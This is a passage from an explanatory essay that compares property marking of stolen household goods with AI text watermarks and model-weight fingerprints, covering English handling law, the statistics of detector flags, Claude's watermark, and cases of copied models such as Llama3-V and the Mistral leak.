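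| Genuine | The householder remembers writing it | Nobody outside Anthropic should have the key | The owner published a dated commitment |
| Source | Somebody at that address once owned the laptop | Claude processed the text | The model descends from the owner's |
| Taken or misused | The householder reported a burglary | The rules for the essay banned AI | The licence did not allow the use |
| Person responsible | How the holder got the laptop, and what the holder knew | Who gave the text to Claude | Who copied the weights |

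How much of the list an investigator needs to establish depends on whether the aim is to return the goods or to convict someone. Stuart Miller Solicitors, an English law firm, advises that stolen goods still belong to the original owner even if a later buyer didn't know they were stolen. Police can therefore return a laptop without finding the burglar, once they know whose it was and that the owner had not sold it or given it away. To convict the person who had the laptop, they need to establish everything on the list.

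### Ownership and guilty knowledge

Under section 22 of the *Theft Act 1968*, people in England and Wales commit the offence of handling if they dishonestly receive stolen goods, or help someone else keep, move or sell them, "knowing or believing them to be stolen goods". The maximum sentence is 14 years, twice the maximum for theft. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Theft Act Offences*, prosecutors must prove both that the goods were stolen and that the defendant knew or believed it at the time.

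A UV mark helps prove a theft only indirectly. XY52RS50 on the back of a television is evidence that somebody at number 50 once owned it, but that person may have sold it, given it away or left it behind when they moved. Police can use the postcode to find a householder, who can say whether the television disappeared in a burglary and when.

If prosecutors prove that goods were stolen recently and the holder has no credible explanation for having them, a jury may use its common sense and conclude that the holder stole or handled them. The College of Policing advises that marking schemes work only if police find suspected stolen goods quickly, because officers have to get their detection equipment to the goods. Finding them quickly also strengthens the jury's inference, since it is much harder to explain having a television that was stolen last week than one that was stolen six years ago.

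Guilty knowledge is a separate matter. In 1971, police in Stratford-upon-Avon charged a man with handling a stolen electric kettle. The law report, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), describes a subjective test, under which the defendant had to know or believe that the kettle was stolen, or suspect it and deliberately shut his eyes. The law has since become more favourable to defendants. The Crown Prosecution Service, citing a 1984 case, tells prosecutors that suspicion is not enough, even if the defendant deliberately ignored the signs.

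An invisible mark, such as a UV mark, is particularly poor evidence that a buyer knew the goods were stolen, because the buyer can't see it. A postcode engraved across the front of the kettle would have been hard to miss, and a buyer who saw it would have had to explain why they bought a kettle with a stranger's address on it. But a buyer who decides to keep the goods after the police have read the mark and told them about the theft may commit a separate offence.

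Marks on other goods can help prosecutors, because section 27(3) of the Act lets them use a defendant's possession of other stolen goods as evidence of knowledge if those goods were stolen no more than 12 months before the alleged handling. Suppose police search a garage and find a marked laptop from a June burglary and a marked television from a March burglary. The television is evidence that the holder recognised the laptop as stolen, since people who have dealt with stolen goods usually know what to look out for. Prosecutors must first prove that the laptop was stolen, and the television is not evidence of that.

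Police often can't tell whether the person with the stolen goods was the burglar or a later receiver. English courts can convict that person of theft without deciding who broke into the house, because somebody who dishonestly receives stolen goods takes over the owner's rights in them, which counts as a further theft. The court must still find that the person was dishonest, and a security mark can't prove that.

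### How much a detector's flag is worth

The probability that a flagged file is marked depends on both the detector's error rates and the share of tested files that are marked. Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and somebody runs it on 10,000 files.

| Marked files in the batch | Marked files flagged | Unmarked files flagged | Share of flags that are right |
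|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 9.5 | 98% |
| 100 | 95 | 9.9 | 91% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

Every row uses the same detector, which wrongly flags about ten files each time because nearly all the files are unmarked. These false flags are a small fraction of all flags in the first batch but about half in the last.

The calculation is easier with odds. A flag is 0.95 ÷ 0.001 = 950 times as likely for a marked file as for an unmarked one, so it multiplies by 950 the odds that the file is marked. In the last batch, the odds start at 10 to 9,990 and become 9,500 to 9,990, slightly worse than even.

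Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a technical explanation of the method, notes that the operator chooses an acceptable false positive rate. People easily mistake that rate, 0.1% in these batches, for the chance that flagged text is unmarked, which is about 2% in the first batch and about 51% in the last. Anthropic writes that its key can be used to answer the question "What is the likelihood this was partly written by Claude?" The key gives a score, and turning that score into a likelihood requires an assumption about how common Claude's text is among the texts people submit.

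When marked files are rare, catching more of them hardly raises the share of flags that are correct. If the detector caught all ten marked files in the last batch, that share would rise only from 49% to 50%. If its false positive rate fell to 0.01% instead, the share would rise to about 90%.

Other evidence can have the same effect. On its detector portal, Google advises people to collect more than one piece of evidence before they decide, as Rijo reports, and acknowledges that in very rare cases the detector reacts to content that never had a watermark. Suppose an investigator who gets a flag in the last batch also finds an unrelated clue that is 20 times as common among marked files as among unmarked ones. The chance that the file is marked then rises from 49% to 95%. Running the same detector on the same file again adds nothing, because a detector that wrongly flags a file once will normally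 do so again.

The reason for testing a file also matters. A teacher who tests one essay because the student couldn't explain its argument starts with better odds than one who tests everything the school receives. The 49% applies to a file picked from the last batch with no other reason for suspicion.

Even a correct flag may not prove misconduct. Suppose 98% of a university's flags are correct, but 30% of the marked essays come from students who had permission to use Claude for translation or polishing. Then only 0.98 × 0.70, or about 69%, of the flagged essays would break the rules. A perfect detector would raise that to 70%. The university would learn more by asking students how they wrote their essays than by buying a better detector.

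### When the detector finds nothing

A clean result is weaker evidence than a flag. Take 1,000 files, of which AI systems made 500, and suppose that 60% of the AI-made files carry a mark that the detector can read. With the same error rates, the results are:

- The detector flags 285 of the 300 marked files and misses 15.
- The other 200 AI-made files have no mark to find.
- People made the remaining 500 files, and the detector flags at most one of them.

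About 715 files therefore come back clean, and 215 of those, or 30%, are AI-made. A clean result lowers the chance that a file is AI-made from 50% to 30%, which still leaves plenty of doubt.

Most of the doubt comes from AI-made files that never had a mark. Even with a perfect detector, 200 of the 700 clean files would still be AI-made, or about 29%. If the share of AI-made files with a mark rose from 60% to 95%, the figure would fall to about 9%, even with the original imperfect detector. The number of companies whose marks a detector covers therefore matters more here than its accuracy.

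An accused student can't use a test that finds no mark to prove innocence either, because the essay may have come from another company's AI. A missing mark is even weaker evidence for household goods, because so few people mark their belongings that an officer who finds no ink on a television has learned almost nothing about whether somebody stole it.

### The legal weight of Claude's mark

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* points out that when a press officer drafts a statement and has Claude tidy or translate it, the statement may carry Claude's mark. A journalist who found the mark could correctly report that Claude had processed the text, but might be wrong to report that Claude had written it.

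Anthropic warns that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive", partly because somebody may have changed the text or combined it with other material afterwards. The company also says that the mark has no bearing on who owns a text or who is legally responsible for it. For example, whoever publishes a libellous press release is still responsible for the libel.

The mark doesn't show whether a publisher has broken the EU's rules on disclosure. Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, explains that an organisation generally has to label AI-generated text only if it publishes it to inform people about a matter of public interest, such as public health or the administration of justice. No label is needed if a person has properly reviewed the text, beyond checking its grammar, and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Suppose a city council publishes advice about a heatwave and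 a detector finds Claude's mark in it. Whether the council should have labelled the advice depends on whether an official reviewed it, which the council can show with a record of the review.

The hidden mark also does not exempt the council from labelling the advice if the duty applies. The European Commission has said that, for deepfakes, a watermark only software can read does not replace a notice people can see. Barnes & Thornburg expects the same to apply to text.

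Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Ghost in the Text*, from another American firm, is more dismissive, and goes too far when it calls a mark that can appear on proofread text and be missing from generated text "a compliance artifact, not a provenance tool". Such a mark can still be good evidence that Claude processed a particular text, which may be what a newspaper needs to know if a contributor has denied using AI at all. But it is poor evidence of who wrote the text, and an employer or university that uses it to decide authorship will sometimes punish the wrong people.

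### Descent from another model

Similarly, a fingerprint in model weights supports only the conclusion that one model descends from another. Whether anybody broke the law depends on the licence.

In March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The connection became public after Moonshot's staff examined Composer 2, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). A Cursor employee then said that about a quarter of the pretraining came from Kimi and that Cursor had done the rest.

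Tech Newsday's *Cursor's Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* reports that Moonshot at first raised concerns about the licence. The licence requires a company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to credit Kimi prominently in commercial products, and Cursor's reported revenue exceeded that. Moonshot later confirmed, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, that Cursor had access through a hosting company as part of what it called an "authorized commercial partnership". Cursor's co-founder conceded that the company should have mentioned Kimi from the start.

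A perfect fingerprint test would have given the same result with or without that partnership. Even Moonshot's staff seem to have drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct match, presumably because they did not know about the contract. An owner should therefore check its licences and sales records before it accuses anyone.

Errors in the test also matter if an owner screens many models. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) compared the weights of 60 pairs of related models and 90 pairs of unrelated ones and classified every pair correctly. The method's real error rate may be very low, but 90 unrelated pairs are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 3%. If five in 1,000 published models were copies, a test with that rate would produce about 30 false matches and at most five real ones.

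### How real copies came to light

The best-known leak of a marked model took place in January 2024. A user called "Miqu Dev" posted the language model miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. People noticed that it performed unusually well and used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model, as VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports.

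This is the closest any public case comes to a property-marking scheme. An owner marked the item in advance, somebody took it, and the owner later recognised it and knew which customer to blame. But Mensch did not explain what the watermark was or whether Mistral had used it to trace the leak, so the word "watermarked" in his statement is not evidence that it did. Mistral may have given each customer a different mark, or it may have had only a few early customers and identified the right one from its records.

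A few months later, developers identified a copied model without relying on a planted mark. On 29 May 2024, two Stanford undergraduates and a third developer announced Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. They said anyone could train it for under $500. A Hugging Face user, pzc163, publicly accused them of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese model, and listed the similarities. The code looked the same apart from reformatting and new variable names. The MiniCPM team found that Llama3-V ran on their own code once they renamed its parameters.

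The most persuasive evidence that the weights were copied was Llama3-V's unusual ability to read Chinese characters on bamboo strips from the Warring States period (475–221 BC). The MiniCPM team had trained their model to do this using scans that they had labelled themselves and never released. Similar code did not prove that the weights were copied, and some resemblance between the models was to be expected because both used Meta's Llama 3.

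The team gave about 1,000 images of these characters to several models built on Llama 3 and counted how often each pair gave exactly the same answer. Llama3-V and MiniCPM agreed on 87% of the images, and no other pair agreed on any. Llama3-V got 236 images wrong and MiniCPM got 194 wrong, including 182 that Llama3-V also got wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the overlap would have been only about 46 images (0.236 × 0.194 × 1,000).

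Shared mistakes are stronger evidence than shared successes, because two models that had each learned the characters would agree whenever both were right. If the test used exactly 1,000 images, both models were right on 752 of them and agreed on about 870, so they gave the same wrong answer on roughly 118. Some images may be hard to read, which would explain why both models failed on them but not why they so often made the same mistake.

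The ability to read the bamboo characters worked much like a planted fingerprint, though nobody had meant it to. It was rare, its owner had kept the training data private, and outsiders had no reason to suspect it was there. It also had an advantage over nonsense prompts with fixed answers, since a judge can easily understand why nobody else could have learned to read unpublished scans.

The South China Morning Post reported that the undergraduates apologised and said they had taken the model down. They blamed the third developer, who had written the code. Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model* called a lawsuit unlikely, and noted that MiniCPM's open licence would have allowed the use if the developers had given proper credit. As with Cursor, the complaint was about the missing credit.

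A Beijing court has ruled on a copied model that also had no planted mark. In June 2020 the video app Douyin launched an effect that turned users' faces into manga characters. Seven weeks later the company Yiruike launched a very similar one in its B612 app. In March 2025 the appeal court upheld the ruling against Yiruike under unfair-competition law rather than copyright law, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025).

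*科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from the Beijing city authorities, reports that experts compared the two models and found that their structure and the data in their layers were highly alike. The pictures the models produced also had the same flaws. Yiruike replied that an outside developer had made its model independently, but it could not produce adequate records of the design, training or adjustment. According to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, the court considered the comparison together with Yiruike's opportunity to copy the model and its lack of records, and found it highly probable that Yiruike had used Douyin's model directly.

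That reasoning includes steps that a fingerprint can't establish. The comparison linked the models, and the missing records helped to rule out an innocent explanation. The casebook also warns that similarities can arise lawfully when developers build on public research, so a company that keeps good training records has some protection against a false match.

No publicly reported theft since the Mistral leak appears to have been proved by a planted mark. In the Pangu dispute, the accusers compared statistics of the weights instead. One reason may be that planted fingerprints are still rare in commercial models, and another that owners who use them keep quiet, since evidence from a secret prompt is weaker once everybody knows the prompt. Settlements and internal investigations also leave no public record. The absence of cases is therefore only weak evidence that the marks don't work, but it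 means we don't know how they would perform in a real dispute.

Planted marks might be especially useful where an owner can prove that somebody took material but not that a rival used it. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes this problem in allegations that departing employees of the AI company xAI copied its source code. Without access to the rival's systems, data and weights, it may be impossible to tell whether stolen code contributed to a particular ability. If the employees had taken weights, a fingerprint could prove that the rival used them. It would not help with source code, because a rival could use the code to train a new model from random weights that contained no fingerprint.

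### What the owner gets back

Model weights are like the photographs on a stolen laptop. When police return the laptop, the owner gets the laptop and the photographs back. The thief no longer has the laptop, but a thief who copied the photographs before the police arrived still has them.

An owner who identifies a copy therefore has to choose among remedies that limit or compensate for the loss.

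| Remedy | What the owner needs | What it can achieve | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown | A host willing to act on the complaint | Removes a public copy | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Injunction | A court order against a known defendant | Stops that defendant from using or sharing the model | Copies held by strangers or beyond the court's reach |
| Damages | Proof of wrongdoing and some basis for the sum | Pays for some of the loss | Every copy |
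| Tracing the leaking recipient | A different mark in each recipient's copy, or good records | Cuts off the source and supports a claim against it | Every copy already made |

A takedown works best within hours. Llama3-V had several thousand downloads before its developers removed it. If 3,000 people had a copy and 99% of them deleted it, 30 people would still have it, and any of them could publish it again. The MiniCPM team put a copy back online so that others could check the evidence.

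Mistral does not seem to have tried. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and the files were still there when VentureBeat published its report. By then, another user had produced an unquantised version. Attribution harmed nobody and may have been worth more to Mistral than a takedown, especially since the leaked model was old. A company whose newest model leaked would have much more reason to go to court.

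An injunction works better against a company with a product, because the company has an address and customers and could be penalized for ignoring the order. It does little against an anonymous person with a hard drive. Damages have the same limitation, and the court may award less than the claimant wanted. Douyin asked for more than 5 million yuan and got 1.5 million, plus 100,000 for its costs. The court dismissed its other claims, including its request for an order to stop.

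Tracing a leaked copy to its recipient can prevent another leak, though it can't undo the first. But a mark that differs between customers identifies only the customer, and it was an employee of one of Mistral's customers who leaked its model. If 40 people at the company had access, the customer would need its own access records to find out which of them leaked it. The owner could give each employee a separately marked copy, but would then have to manage 40 times as many marks.

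For AI-generated content there is usually nothing to return. A platform can label a fake picture or remove it, and a university can make a student write the essay again. But the label or removal comes too late for people who have already seen the picture, and some of them will have passed it on.

### Whether announced marks deter misuse

If a mark can't restore what was lost, preventing the loss matters more. AI marks might deter misuse in the same way as the sticker on a front door might deter burglary, because people may behave better if they expect to be identified. In the burglary trials, the deterrent effect was short-lived at best, and no published study appears to have measured it for AI watermarks or fingerprints.

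In OpenAI's internal research, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked their text, according to Chamberlain Hrdlicka. This is the closest thing to evidence of deterrence, but it is a poor measure because it records what people expected to do and doesn't separate students who wanted to cheat from office workers who feared that colleagues would think less of them. Some of those users might also have moved to a chatbot without a watermark, in which case OpenAI would have lost customers without reducing misuse.

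Chamberlain Hrdlicka also advises businesses to tell employees that unauthorised use of AI is about to become far easier to detect. Most employers can't act on that warning, because Anthropic's text detector isn't open to them for that purpose. The warning would be like a sticker on a house where nothing is marked, and it might deter employees until they noticed that nobody was ever caught.

A university could properly test whether warning students about a watermark reduces misuse. It could randomly choose half of its courses and tell only the students in those courses that Claude's text carries a watermark and that staff may check for it. Researchers would need a measure of misuse other than the watermark, since students who switched to an unmarked model would look as if they had stopped cheating. Short interviews about the essays would be enough, if the interviewers didn't know which students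 had received the warning.

Researchers have even less evidence about whether watermarks deter leaks of model weights. An employee leaked a Mistral model that carried a watermark, but a single leak can't show how many others the watermark prevented. We also don't know whether the employee had heard about the watermark, which could have deterred them only if they knew it was there.
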